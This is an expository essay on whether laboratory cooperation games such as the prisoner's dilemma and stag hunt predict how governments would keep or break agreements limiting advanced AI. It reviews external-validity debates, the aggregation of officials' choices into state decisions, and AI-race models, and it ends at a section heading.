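# Do laboratory games predict how states negotiate? External validity and forecasts of defection in AI diplomacy

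## Strategic games, states and the meaning of external validity

Economists and psychologists study cooperation and bargaining by having people play strategic games, which are small situations with fixed rules where each player's earnings depend on the other player's choice as well as their own. Most of the players are students or online workers playing for small sums. Scholars of international relations use the same games to describe arms races and treaties, with governments as the players, and writers on AI policy now use them to ask whether rival powers could agree to limit advanced AI and then keep to the agreement. Although the games look the same on paper, the laboratory results may not apply to governments. Whether they do is a question of external validity, which means whether a finding holds for people, settings, treatments and outcomes other than those in the original study.

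Take one inference of this kind: students cooperate about half the time in this game, so two governments might too. "About half" is a fair description of some players. Capraro (2018), in *Women are slightly more cooperative than men*, pooled 31 online experiments on the prisoner's dilemma (defined below) with 7,322 people in the United States, and found average cooperation of 49.7% among women and 45.2% among men. Those were online workers, as it happens, and students tend to cooperate less. To get from there to governments, one has to assume that:

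- the two governments rank the possible outcomes in the same order as the players of the game;
- "about half" is a fact about people in general, and not about these players and these particular payoffs;
- a government chooses the way a single person does;
- the rate stays put when the stake is national security and the public is watching, where Capraro's players stood to lose between 10 and 50 cents in private;
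- one anonymous choice resembles one move in a relationship that is decades old and will continue;
- choosing "cooperate" on a screen corresponds to something a state does, such as honouring a limit that nobody can fully check.

The arithmetic is also wrong. If half of all players cooperate and the experimenter pairs them at random, both members of a pair cooperate only about a quarter of the time. If governments cooperated at the laboratory rate, at least one of the two would defect in about three cases out of four.

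### Three games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Researchers call the four payoffs T (the temptation to defect on a cooperator, here 5), R (the reward for mutual cooperation, 3), P (the punishment for mutual defection, 1) and S (the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating alone, 0). *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses the two standard conditions. The first, T > R > P > S, makes defection the better choice whatever the other player does. The second, 2R > T + S, gives the pair the highest total payoff when both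 cooperate (here 6, against 5 when only one does).

Swapping the 5 and the 3 gives a stag hunt, in which cooperating is best if the other side cooperates and defecting is best if it does not.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best choice now depends on the probability, p, that A assigns to B cooperating. Cooperating earns A 5p on average, and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, so A should cooperate only if p is above one third. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting is better at every value of p.

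In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. A player who rejects a low offer gives up money to avoid terms that seem unfair, so the game is a rough model of a state that rejects a treaty it would gain from.

### Defection from payoffs and defection from fear

"They will defect" can therefore be a claim about what a government wants or about what it expects its rival to do. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) bases the prediction on payoffs alone. It gives each competing economy a security utility equal to its own AI capability minus some positive multiple of its rival's. Slowing down for safety lowers the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so racing is better whatever the government believes about its rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum,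 2025) presents the same structure as a prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, in order to reject it. The paper warns that only the ordering of such numbers is meaningful.

The utility in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* has no term for a disaster that would strike both sides. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds one for the cost of losing control of a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far beyond human performance in nearly every economically relevant domain. Each state in the model then has two thresholds for this cost. If a state perceives the cost to be below the lower threshold, it races even against a rival that pauses, and if it perceives the cost to be above the higher threshold, it pauses even against a rival that races. If both states' perceived costs fall between their thresholds, each would pause if it trusted the other to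 pause, so the game is a stag hunt. The paper calls this world "Trust" and calls the world in which racing is the only stable outcome "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma.

A prediction can also rest on both payoffs and beliefs. If the payoff for defecting on a cooperator in the stag hunt rises from 3 to 4.5, mutual cooperation is still each side's favourite outcome, but for cooperation to be worthwhile, A must now be more than two-thirds sure that B will cooperate, up from one-third. A forecaster who expects defection in that game is making a claim about both the size of the temptation and the level of trust, and could be wrong about either.

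The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, good evidence that the rival is holding back is enough to make holding back worthwhile. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the same evidence does not deter cheating, because a government certain of its rival's restraint still gets 5 by defecting and 3 by complying. Deterrence then requires a change in the payoffs, such as a penalty or the prospect of enough future dealings for retaliation to hurt. AI diplomacy may involve both games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, maps races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt.

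Laboratory results blur the distinction further, because experimenters control the money but not what players want. Gächter and colleagues say that their payoffs are material and make no claim about utility. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about money should defect whatever they expect the other player to do. In their student sample, though, players who thought the other was 10 percentage points more likely to cooperate were about 6 points more likely to cooperate themselves. This correlation is consistent with players wanting to cooperate with cooperators and hating to be exploited. For such players, the game is a stag hunt even though the monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. A table of military or economic gains could misrepresent the game governments are playing in the same way.

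### What a prediction of defection asserts

To defect is to choose the option that gains at the other side's expense. In AI diplomacy, it means refusing or secretly breaking an agreed limit. Writers on AI races use the word for different things. For Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a state races if its actions on AI are driven primarily by the goal of reaching artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as the most competent humans across cognitive work) before others. An outsider can hardly observe that motive. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing means continuing with standard safety measures instead of halting. In one *GT-HarmBench* scenario, a defence minister either signs and enforces a verifiable limit on autonomous weapons or accelerates, so signing and complying are a single choice.

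A testable forecast has to name the actor, the act, the monitoring in force and the deadline. One example is that, within three years of signing, at least one of two signatories will train a model above the agreed computing limit without declaring it, while inspectors may visit only declared data centres. If the act is refusing to sign instead, the probability may be quite different, and so may the relevant experiments, since refusing terms is more like the ultimatum game and cheating is more like the prisoner's dilemma. Monitoring affects both what a state would risk doing and what others would learn about it. If, to use invented numbers, the chance of a secret breach were 30% and inspectors would catch half of all breaches before the deadline, the public record would show a breach with probability 15%, and a forecaster who had correctly said 30% would look too pessimistic.

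### What has to carry over

Most social scientists use a definition of external validity from the methodologists Shadish, Cook and Campbell. Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, quote it and complain that critics reduce it to the question of who took part. Students differ from diplomats, but experiments can also differ from state negotiations in setting, treatment and outcome. The setting may be an hour at a screen rather than months of talks. The treatment, the condition that the experimenter changes, may be a typed promise rather than an exchange of formal declarations and inspection reports. The outcome may be one click rather than years of compliance with a treaty. Any of these differences can matter more than the sample. Druckman and Kam give the example of a series of experiments in which political messages changed people's opinions. The effects shrank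 drastically once participants could choose whether to receive the message, as people outside a laboratory can.

In *Non est Disputandum de Generalizability?*, a survey of the debate written as a satirical trial, List (2020) writes that the closer a study is to its target in time, place, population and decision environment, the more similar the responses should be. He also reports a concern about artificial limits on what people may choose, which seems important for diplomacy. A prisoner's dilemma offers two options, whereas a government can stall, sign with reservations, reinterpret a clause or ask to renegotiate.

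Whether a finding carries over also depends on whether someone wants to use its level or its treatment effect. A level is how often or how much people do something, such as the share who cooperate. A treatment effect is the direction and size of the change in behaviour when the experimenter changes one condition. Gächter and colleagues' experiments, which give an example of each, had students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online job platform, play the same eight prisoner's dilemmas, which differed in their payoffs.

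Cooperation rates differed even between these two groups. Students cooperated between 28% and 49% of the time, depending on the game, and online workers between 40% and 60%, with the workers cooperating more in all eight games. Rates also change over time. Discover's *Study Shows Cooperation Among Strangers Is Increasing* describes an analysis of 511 American experiments with young adults, in which the cooperation rate rose from 38% in 1956 to 46% in 2017.

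The direction of the effects was more consistent across the two groups. A higher temptation to defect lowered cooperation in both, and a larger gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection raised it in both.

Gächter and colleagues measure temptation as (T − R)/T. When each online worker played all eight games, a rise of 0.1 in that index cut cooperation by about 5 percentage points. In a second study, about 1,600 workers from the same platform each played only one game, and the same rise cut cooperation by about 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The payoffs were of the same kind, and having each worker play one game instead of eight removed nearly all of the effect. The gain from mutual cooperation still mattered in the second study. An effect that has the same direction in two groups of people can therefore still depend on the format of the experiment.

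Kessler and Vesterlund (2015), in *The External Validity of Laboratory Experiments*, use a framework from the economists Falk and Heckman to explain why the size of an effect is so much harder to transfer than its direction. In this framework, behaviour is Y = f(X₁, X₂, …, X_N), where X₁ is the condition the experimenter changes and the other Xs are everything else that affects Y. The size of the effect carries over only if the influence of X₁ is separable from that of the other Xs and Y is linear in X₁. The direction carries over as long as Y always moves the same way when X₁ rises, whatever the values of the other Xs. They give the example of an auction in which the winner tends to be whoever most overestimated the prize. With student bidders, adding more bidders raised the seller's revenue. Kessler and Vesterlund expect that it would also raise revenue with oil executives, but by a different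 amount.

The weaker condition can still fail for governments. Announcing a deal publicly might make an individual more likely to keep it, to protect their reputation, but make a leader less likely to keep it if voters at home detest the other side.

### Five differences between a laboratory and a state

Much of the recent argument began with the economists Levitt and List. According to Kessler and Vesterlund's summary, they named five ways in which laboratories differ from the economic settings of interest: scrutiny, anonymity, context, stakes and population. The list needs slight changes for governments, because a government is not a person and it faces the same rivals over time.

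Experimenters mostly recruit whoever is easy to reach, whereas the people who make and negotiate policy have had long careers that select for some traits and train others. Laboratory participants also choose alone. The defence minister in the *GT-HarmBench* scenario has to reckon with a parliament, a worried public and weapons laboratories, and all their views must somehow be combined into one national choice. The stakes and the audience differ too, and they tend to grow together. On the television game show *Golden Balls*, contestants played a prisoner's dilemma for sums far above laboratory pay. *Correlates of Cooperation in a One-Shot High-Stakes Televised Prisoners' Dilemma* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2012) found that they cooperated less when more money was at stake.

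The fourth difference, how long the relationship lasts, may well discourage defection instead, because a state that cheats has to deal with its victim again. Laboratory games can include some repeated interaction. The two players in the AI race game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) meet for nine rounds on average, but governments deal with each other for decades. Because the differences may not all have the same effect, the fact that states are not students is no reason by itself to raise or lower a forecast of defection.

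The last difference is how abstract the task is. Gächter and colleagues labelled the two options "A" and "B", and participants in the eight-game study had to answer eight questions correctly about the payoffs from every combination of options before each choice. Nobody tells governments their payoffs, and two ministries of the same government can disagree about what a lead in AI is worth, how likely a disaster is and whether the rival has already broken its word, and therefore about which game they are in.

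## The case that laboratory play says little about states

If two ministries can disagree about which game their government is playing, it is hard to say whose behaviour a laboratory result should predict. Robert Powell, a political scientist known for game-theoretic models of war, raised this objection to behavioural international relations, which revises theories of state conduct using evidence on how people actually make choices. *Research Bets and Behavioral IR* (Powell, 2017) argues that this research programme can go in two directions and that both have problems.

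### Powell's dilemma

The actors in most theories of international relations are aggregates such as states, ministries, interest groups, parties and rebel factions, while the participants in experiments are individuals. One response is to keep the state as the actor and give it non-standard preferences, beliefs or ways of deciding, meaning ones that depart from the textbook picture of a consistent, self-interested maximiser. A modeller might assume, for instance, that governments hate being exploited, as many laboratory players seem to. The model might predict well, but the experiments that suggested the assumption observed students and online workers, not governments, so the evidence for it would have to come from states. This is why Powell calls the link between such assumptions and the behavioural findings weak.

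Prospect theory, which rests on robust experimental evidence, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that they avoid risk over gains but accept it over losses. To apply the theory to a government, a modeller has to assume what the government's reference point is. In a laboratory the experimenter can influence the reference point by telling people what they start with. A government that trails in AI might take today's gap as its reference point, in which case a treaty that freezes the gap involves no loss. If it takes parity as its reference point instead, the same treaty makes a loss permanent, and a gamble on secret development looks attractive. Kahler (1998), in *Rationality in International Relations*, points out that prospect theory has no theory of reference points, and that scholars who applied it to foreign policy reached very different conclusions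 about its overall effect.

The other direction is to make individuals the actors and derive the state's choice from theirs. Laboratory evidence then applies more directly, but the modeller must explain aggregation, the process by which many individuals' choices become a government's choice. Powell judges that international relations theory has long faced this obstacle and mostly has not overcome it.

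Suppose five officials decide whether to honour an AI agreement, and each independently favours doing so with probability 40%. This figure is invented, but it is within the range of cooperation rates that Gächter and colleagues found among students.

| How the government decides | Chance that it honours the agreement |
|---|---|
| All five must favour honouring it | 1% |
| A majority decides | 32% |
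| One leader decides alone | 40% |
| Any one official can secure compliance | 92% |

The same fact about individuals is consistent with either almost certain defection or almost certain cooperation by a state. Real officials are also not independent of each other, since leaders choose their advisers and advisers influence one another.

A group may also have no stable preference. Suppose one faction prefers signing to stalling and stalling to racing, a second ranks stalling first, then racing, then signing, and a third ranks racing first, then signing, then stalling. A majority then prefers signing to stalling, stalling to racing, and racing to signing. These preferences form a cycle, so the outcome depends on the order of the votes. Kahler, drawing on the political scientist Robert Jervis, lists such cycling among the reasons governments can look less rational than the people in them. Another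 is that groups with different preferences alternate in power, which matters for any agreement that must outlast the government that signed it.

A forecaster also cannot assume that governments simply show individual behavior in a weaker form. In *The Behavioral Revolution and International Relations*, Hafner-Burton, Haggard and colleagues (2017) mention early work on "groupthink", in which group decision-making amplifies individual biases. But they add that states design institutions partly to reduce such biases, for example by making sure that competing views are heard.

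Sidney Verba raised this complaint in 1961. By Kahler's account, he objected that findings from experiments and clinics might not transfer to foreign policy, and that both psychological and rational models were too readily extended from persons to organisations. He advised adding psychological complexity only where it explained more. Powell's conclusion is similar. Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, describe it as a "methodological bet". A bet about which research will be productive is a weaker claim than that individual psychology never affects policy.

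### Levitt and List on measured behaviour

Powell's objection would stand even if experiments measured individuals perfectly. Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?*, doubt that the measurements describe even the same individuals once they leave the laboratory. In their model, person i chooses an action a to maximise

U_i(a, v, n, s) = M_i(a, v, n, s) + W_i(a, v)

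where W is the effect on the person's wealth, M is the moral payoff, v is the size of the stakes, n is the strength of the social norm against the action, and s is how closely others scrutinise it. Someone who defects in a prisoner's dilemma gains in W and usually loses in M. A cooperation rate of 45% therefore reflects the values of v, n and s in that experiment as well as the people who took part, and a change in any of them could change the rate.

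People in the model give up money to avoid doing what they feel is wrong. Levitt and List expect a great deal of altruism among family members, close friends and comrades-in-arms, but rival governments have no such ties. Officials may also feel that their duty is to their own citizens, in which case they would feel that restraint is wrong, instead of cheating. Both points suggest that states defect more often than people do in the laboratory.

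Scrutiny affects secret breaches and open refusals to sign differently, though both count as defection in AI diplomacy. Laboratory participants know that a researcher is recording their choices, and Levitt and List think this makes them behave better than they would unobserved. Sports-card dealers, for example, rewarded generous offers with better cards in the laboratory, but at a card show they did so only when their reputations were at risk. A covert training run is closer to the unobserved case, so a forecaster who relies on laboratory rates will underestimate secret breaches. Refusing to sign happens in public, where scrutiny could make refusal more or less likely, depending on whether the audience admires toughness or compromise.

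Levitt and List typically expect wealth (W) to gain weight relative to morality (M) as the stakes rise. They allow for exceptions because the moral cost can rise too (people forgive shoplifting more readily than embezzling millions), and they call the evidence only partly consistent with their prediction. For AI, their prediction points towards defection if the material game is a prisoner's dilemma, but not necessarily if it is a stag hunt, where self-interest already favours mutual restraint.

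It is harder to predict whether context would raise or lower defection. Levitt and List cite an experiment by Ross and Ward in which defection rates in a prisoner's dilemma varied widely depending on whether it was called the "Community" game or the "Wall Street" game. People also bring context with them. Henrich and colleagues ran nearly identical games in 15 small-scale communities. In one, the public goods game, each member of a group decides how much to pay into a common pot. The Orma recognised it as similar to their own collections for roads and schools, and gave generously. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, proposers in the ultimatum game made low offers and responders often rejected them. Diplomats would presumably bring memories of arms control agreements, including past cheating, and might treat an AI agreement as another of these. Whether that raises or lowers defection depends on which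 memories they bring.

The selection of participants could also bias a forecast in either direction. Volunteers for experiments may be unusually keen to cooperate and win approval, while markets may reward people who care less about others. If so, laboratory rates of cooperation would be too high for any profession that selects for hard bargaining. But Levitt and List also report that chief executives in Costa Rica were considerably more trusting and trustworthy than students there.

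Selection also limits estimates of treatment effects. Al-Ubaydli and List (2013), in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results in Economics*, note that an ordinary laboratory experiment estimates the effect only for people who agree to take part. If officials who decline to play would react differently to, say, a promise or an inspection report, randomising correctly among the volunteers will not correct for the difference.

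Levitt and List add two more differences. One is that experiments artificially limit players' options, a point List also made in his satirical trial. In a dictator game, one player divides a sum and the other has no say. Players often give a substantial amount when they can only give, but little when the rules also let them take up to $10 from the other person. States can usually take as well as give, by stealing model weights or cutting off a rival's supply of chips, so an experiment in which the worst option is to give nothing probably overstates how well they would behave.

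The other difference is duration. In a field experiment by Gneezy and List, workers who received an unexpectedly generous wage worked harder for the first few hours, but showed no visible difference over the following days. Goodwill after a summit might fade in the same way. If so, an hour-long experiment would overstate compliance years later.

### Competition between states

Kenneth Waltz, the political scientist behind neorealism, is associated with the argument that competition punishes states that act on their officials' feelings. If so, even knowing exactly how officials feel and how their feelings combine into policy would be of limited use.

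The argument rests on an analogy with markets, which Davis (2022) sets out in *Better than a bet*. The economist Milton Friedman argued that in a highly competitive market, firms that fail to maximise profit go bankrupt, so one can treat the survivors as if they had calculated their best strategy, even though firms may not always do so. Waltz applied this idea to states under anarchy, where no authority stands above them. States that neglect their security "fall by the wayside", and those that remain behave as if they pursued security rationally. Kahler notes that Waltz at first attributed this to both competition and socialisation. Replying to critics in 1986, Waltz gave selection the central place and denied that leaders could make finely calculated decisions, so the argument does not require rational leaders.

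On this argument, a government that kept to an AI computing limit out of goodwill while its rival trained models in secret would fall behind. It would then either copy the rival or lose the power to affect the outcome, and in both cases the generosity that laboratory players show would disappear from world politics. Davis cites experiments and case studies by Kertzer and Rathbun that fit this account. When selfish players could exploit a position of strength, cooperative players came to behave like them over time.

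The strength of the pressure depends on the period. Davis's example of strong pressure is Europe between about 1450 and 1550, when better artillery could breach the castle walls that had let feudal lords withstand most attacks. The minimum size of a viable state rose, and the number of small independent states fell sharply. If a lead in AI proved as decisive as the cannon, Waltz's argument would apply fully. But Davis also cites evidence that state deaths cluster in certain periods, which suggests that the pressure under anarchy is often weaker. Kahler goes further, saying that nobody has established the link between rational action and survival, since states often depart from the rational model, with mixed consequences.

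Selection also depends on what happens to states after they act, and no state has yet disappeared because it kept an agreement on advanced AI. Until one does, the argument depends on leaders foreseeing that danger and acting on it, and what leaders perceive and fear is a matter of psychology.

Competition also hurts states that are exploited, not all states that cooperate. Levitt and List observe that purely selfish players may give up short-term gains to sustain cooperation in an infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. A state that complies only while inspectors can confirm that its rival is complying is not obviously less likely to survive than one that always cheats.

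### How much transfer the objections rule out

These objections leave little reason to infer that governments cooperate at a rate similar to the one measured in a laboratory. That rate depends on the setting, and even an accurate rate for officials could not be applied to a state without a rule for how officials' choices combine into the state's decision.

Al-Ubaydli and List direct the economists' objection at levels and, like Kessler and Vesterlund, have more confidence in the direction of a treatment effect. The example of the five officials illustrates why that direction can also stay the same when individual choices are combined into a government's decision. Suppose better inspection raised each official's chance of favouring compliance from 40% to 50%. The government's chance of complying would rise under every rule in the table, but the size of the increase would vary ninefold, from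 about 2 percentage points if all five must agree to 18 if a majority decides. The increase would be about 5 points if any one official can secure compliance and 10 if a leader decides alone.

The direction of a laboratory effect carries over to a state only if the officials involved react in the same direction. A rival's public threat might make doves more willing to sign an agreement and hawks more willing to race, in which case the direction of the effect depends on who holds power. So a forecaster needs to know roughly who decides and whether those people would react alike. That still requires a theory of how individual reactions combine into a state's choice, but a far less demanding one than would be needed to derive the choice from the psychology of everyone in its government.

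Levitt and List likewise write that some number from the laboratory is better than none, provided that a theoretical model guides its use. They add that their cautions apply equally to data from outside the laboratory. A forecaster who discards the experiments and relies on Cold War arms control faces the same problem, because those treaties had their own stakes, norms and level of scrutiny.

The demand for a full theory of aggregation also counts against rational-actor models. Such a model gives the state one consistent ranking of outcomes, but the three factions whose collective choices formed a cycle have no such ranking as a group, although each faction is consistent. Davis says that the critique applies to rational choice as much as to its alternatives, and quotes Stein (2017), in *The Micro-Foundations of International Relations Theory*, as saying that states cannot think or estimate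 probabilities and only their leaders can. The security utility in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* skips aggregation just as a model of resentful or generous states would.

Defenders of rational-actor models can reply that Waltz's selection argument substitutes for the missing theory, because if competition eliminates states that behave irrationally, it doesn't matter how the survivors reach their decisions. This gives their models an advantage over behavioural ones, but only under certain conditions. Davis expects decisions to fit the rational model better where survival is precarious, where information is easy to get and actors share beliefs about cause and effect, and where domestic institutions correct individual bias. Competition over AI may well be fierce enough. But information about a rival's secret training runs is hard to get, and governments disagree about how likely a disaster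 is, so the case for assuming rational states is weaker here than the intensity of the competition alone would suggest.

The claim that laboratory results do not transfer to states is therefore no reason to expect governments to defect. Someone who fully accepts Powell's case should give the students' cooperation rate a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning that the rate is about equally probable whether the governments are going to cheat or comply. The rate should then barely change a forecast based on other evidence.

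The strength of this case depends partly on whether the aggregation problem is as intractable as Powell judged in 2017. *Psychology and aggregation in International Relations* argues that the problem may be overstated. In records of 2,685 American foreign policy deliberations, Jost and colleagues found that more hawkish groups of advisers were associated with more conflictual decisions, even after accounting for the leader's own disposition. However, they estimated hawkishness from officials' biographies rather than measuring it with a laboratory game.

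## The case that laboratory findings carry over

People who think laboratory findings apply to governments give two reasons, and a forecaster can accept either without the other. The first comes mostly from experimental economists, who argue that an experiment shows the direction in which a condition changes behaviour, and that this direction stays the same elsewhere even if the size of the effect differs. The second comes from behavioural international relations, the programme that Powell criticised. Its proponents argue that particular people make a state's policy, and that they bring their sense of fairness, their habit of returning favours and injuries, and their errors into office.

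### Directions rather than sizes

Levitt and List accepted that a laboratory's qualitative findings probably generalise even where the magnitudes do not. Kessler and Vesterlund quote them on this and complain that the debate centred on magnitudes anyway. They argue that most experimenters never promised to measure magnitudes. Many of the usual statistical tests only assess whether one treatment produced more of something than another. Economists who tested designs for the US government's radio spectrum auctions expected real bidders to respond to the rules in similar ways to laboratory bidders, but did not expect the real auctions to raise the same revenues. The same applies to field experiments. In one fundraising campaign, contributions rose nearly sixfold when the seed money was 67% of the goal instead of 10%, but few people would expect a sixfold rise in every other campaign.

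On this view, a 50% cooperation rate is only a baseline. The experimenter chooses the payoffs, the instructions and the pay, and each choice can change the rate, as changing the payoffs did among Gächter and colleagues' students. An experimenter may prefer a game in which about half the players cooperate, because a treatment can then raise or lower the rate. So the rate isn't meant to predict how anyone else will behave, including other students with different payoffs. But if some change, such as letting players exchange promises, raises the rate, that finding might apply to governments.

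The economist Colin Camerer went further in his reply to Levitt and List. By Kessler and Vesterlund's account, he distinguished two views of experiments. On the policy view, the question is how well the data predict what a policy will do in a particular setting. On the scientific view, the aim is to find general principles, and he argued that it is then irrelevant whether a result generalises from the laboratory to the field. He also thought that the differences Levitt and List had named matter less than they suggested, and that experimenters can remove most of them, apart from participants' knowledge that they are being watched. He saw no evidence that experiments designed to mirror a particular setting fail to generalise to it. He found that laboratory estimates of loss aversion and impatience differ from one another about as much as they differ from field estimates.

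A forecast of defection falls under Camerer's policy view, so his defence of the scientific view doesn't help a forecaster much. Kessler and Vesterlund also reject that defence. They argue that a general rule of behaviour has to hold in other places with similar characteristics, and that an experimenter who expects the sign of a result to change outside the laboratory should not have run the experiment.

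Camerer's standard for comparing the two settings is more useful. It requires only that being a professional make about as much difference in a simulated currency market as it does on the trading floor, so students in the simulation can behave differently from professional traders. By the same standard, students need not negotiate like diplomats, provided that someone has measured how the two groups differ in the same game.

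Some laboratory effects have appeared in the same direction outside the laboratory. In a laboratory study by Andreoni and Vesterlund, women's giving was less sensitive than men's to the cost of giving, and later work found the same difference in how charitable donations respond to tax rates and in how restaurant tips respond to the cost of tipping. In a market example from Al-Ubaydli and List, Vernon Smith found in 1962 that prices in laboratory auctions came close to the competitive level after a few rounds, and List later found a strong tendency toward that level among people bargaining face to face in an actual marketplace. But an agreement on advanced AI meets few of the conditions under which Al-Ubaydli and List mainly expect this kind of transfer: moral concerns are absent, the task is easy to compute, experience matters little or comes quickly, and it makes little difference who takes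 part.

At least one pattern from individual psychology also appears in treaty records. People tend to stay with whatever option applies if they do nothing. Davis reports that Galbraith analysed more than 300 treaties and found that states were more likely to accept an optional commitment when they had to opt out of it than when they had to opt in. The opt-out clauses were not randomly assigned, and negotiators may write them mainly for duties that most states already accept, so the default may explain only part of the difference. Still, the finding suggests that more states would accept an inspection protocol in an AI agreement if it applied unless they opted out.

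### When a direction fails to carry over

In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays their bid whether or not they win. Theory and laboratory experiments indicated that charities would raise more money this way than by other methods. When researchers tried it with real donors, contributions fell. Kessler and Vesterlund trace the reversal to the assumption that everyone takes part. Laboratory participants had to enter the auction, but many real donors stayed away.

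States can also decline to sign a treaty, so a measure that improves compliance among signatories can still reduce restraint overall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an experiment correctly finds that letting players inspect each other's conduct raises the share who comply with an agreement from 40% to 55%, and that the same is true of states that sign an AI treaty. Inspectors might learn where a state keeps its chips and how it trains its models, so suppose also that inspections lower the probability that a state signs from 80% to 50%. The probability that a state signs and complies then falls from 32% (0.8 × 0.40) to 27.5% (0.5 × 0.55), even though the laboratory finding holds for signatories. Inspections would raise that probability only if the probability of signing stayed above about 58%.

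Another reversal between laboratory and field came from the speed of a Dutch auction, in which the price falls until someone accepts it. Laboratory studies found that sealed bids brought in more revenue than Dutch auctions, and a field study found the opposite. The price fell by between 0.75% and 2% of its maximum every second in the laboratory, but by about 5% a day in the field. Katok and Kwasnica then produced both results in the laboratory by changing the speed of the clock, so the difference could be explained without the use of students or the presence of an experimenter. Treaty talks also run far more slowly than any laboratory game, and nobody knows which effects depend on speed.

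Kessler and Vesterlund write that they know of no evidence that the differences in the Levitt–List debate, such as scrutiny and stakes, have reversed a laboratory direction. Their claim covers only those differences; opting out and a slow clock did reverse a laboratory direction. Such cases give theorists a reason to repair the model, which is how Kessler and Vesterlund treat them, but a forecaster has to make a prediction before anyone has repaired it.

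They also argue that if a variable has no effect in a controlled laboratory, it is unlikely to matter in a more complicated environment. A pair of experiments described by Al-Ubaydli and List is a counterexample. Rondeau and List found little laboratory support for the idea that announcing a large donor's gift raises more money. But in a fundraising drive among 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada, the announcement worked quite well. So a forecaster shouldn't dismiss a unilateral pause by a leading state, for example, just because a similar gesture failed to move students.

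A laboratory finding can carry over in direction even when the cause is different. The sports-card dealers who returned generosity in the laboratory mostly did not do so in their own market. According to a column on the economics site VoxEU, dealers there began supplying better cards for higher offers after an independent body started grading cards, especially local dealers, who had the most to gain from a good reputation. Higher offers were then followed by better cards in both settings, but in the market this depended on independent checks. A forecaster could similarly mistake a state's compliance under inspection for goodwill and expect it to continue after the inspectors left.

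Defenders can explain many apparent reversals by stating the principle more abstractly. List documented discrimination against women in the sports-card market, while a study of taxi fares in Lima found that men got worse deals because they were willing to pay more. Kessler and Vesterlund think both results follow from the same principle, that when a person's group helps predict how they will bargain, the market responds in a predictable way. This is reasonable, but a principle can become too abstract to help with forecasting. "States respond to what they expect of their rivals" would fit both a state that signs because it trusts its rival and one that races because it doesn't. A principle is useful in a forecast only if it is specific enough to rule out some outcomes.

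There is also the question of whether the direction was right in the first place. Al-Ubaydli and List give the probability that a positive finding is true as

(1 − β)π / [(1 − β)π + α(1 − π)]

where π is the share of tested hypotheses that are true, 1 − β is the chance that a study detects a true effect, and α is the chance that it reports a false one. With the conventional α of 5% and a detection rate of 80%, a finding in a field where half the hypotheses are true is 94% likely to be true. If only one hypothesis in ten is true, as might be the case for surprising claims, the figure is 64%. One successful replication of the same quality raises that to about 97%.

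Replications that use the same design can still share its peculiarities. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) describes a project in which Huber and colleagues randomly assigned thousands of people to different experimental designs, all testing whether competition affects moral behaviour. The variation due to design was about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Holzmeister and colleagues reviewed 86 studies of this general kind and found that differences in design and analysis mattered more than differences in population. Taking all three into account roughly doubled the standard errors. A result two standard errors from zero would then be only one away, and for someone with no prior view of the effect, the chance that its true sign is the opposite would rise from about 2% to about 16%.

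The review supports the use of students in experiments, since the choice of participants seems to matter less than the design. It also implies that any single experiment is weak evidence, even about the direction of an effect. A forecaster should therefore give most weight to effects that recur across several quite different designs. List, whose earlier papers led many economists to doubt laboratory evidence, now argues that economists should not give it up. In his view, laboratory and field experiments measure different quantities and complement each other. Researchers studying AI treaties have almost no alternative to laboratory evidence, because nobody can randomly assign governments to agreements with and without inspections.

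### States act through people

The argument from leaders' psychology starts with government decisions that are hard to explain by interests and information alone. Hafner-Burton and colleagues begin with the Iraq War. The Clinton and Bush administrations had much the same information about Iraq, but they held different beliefs and acted differently. The United States repeatedly signalled that it was committed to war unless Saddam Hussein credibly revealed that he had dismantled his weapons programmes, but he failed to recognise this.

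Hafner-Burton and colleagues divide the psychology that might affect policy into preferences, beliefs and ways of deciding. Preferences include fairness, dislike of inequality and concern for others. People in experiments share and trust more than standard theory predicts, and Hafner-Burton and colleagues suggest this may help explain why so many states join international institutions and comply with their rules without formal enforcement.

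Beliefs can also make cooperation harder. Herrmann found that people with a strong national attachment were more likely to attribute malign intentions to a country they disliked and benign ones to a country they liked, even when both countries did the same thing. An official with this bias would take a rival's refusal to open a data centre to inspectors as evidence of cheating, and an ally's refusal as ordinary secrecy. In a stag hunt, such a misreading could be enough to start a race that neither government wanted.

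Even strategic skill has mixed effects. Hafner-Burton and colleagues cite evidence that people who reason further ahead cooperate more in repeated stag hunts, because they foresee that their own cooperation will lead the other player to cooperate too. They also report that experienced elites bargain more skilfully but are more prone to overconfidence. The argument from leaders' psychology therefore implies that a forecast should depend on who is in office, rather than assume a general shift towards cooperation or defection.

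### Who decides, and through what institutions

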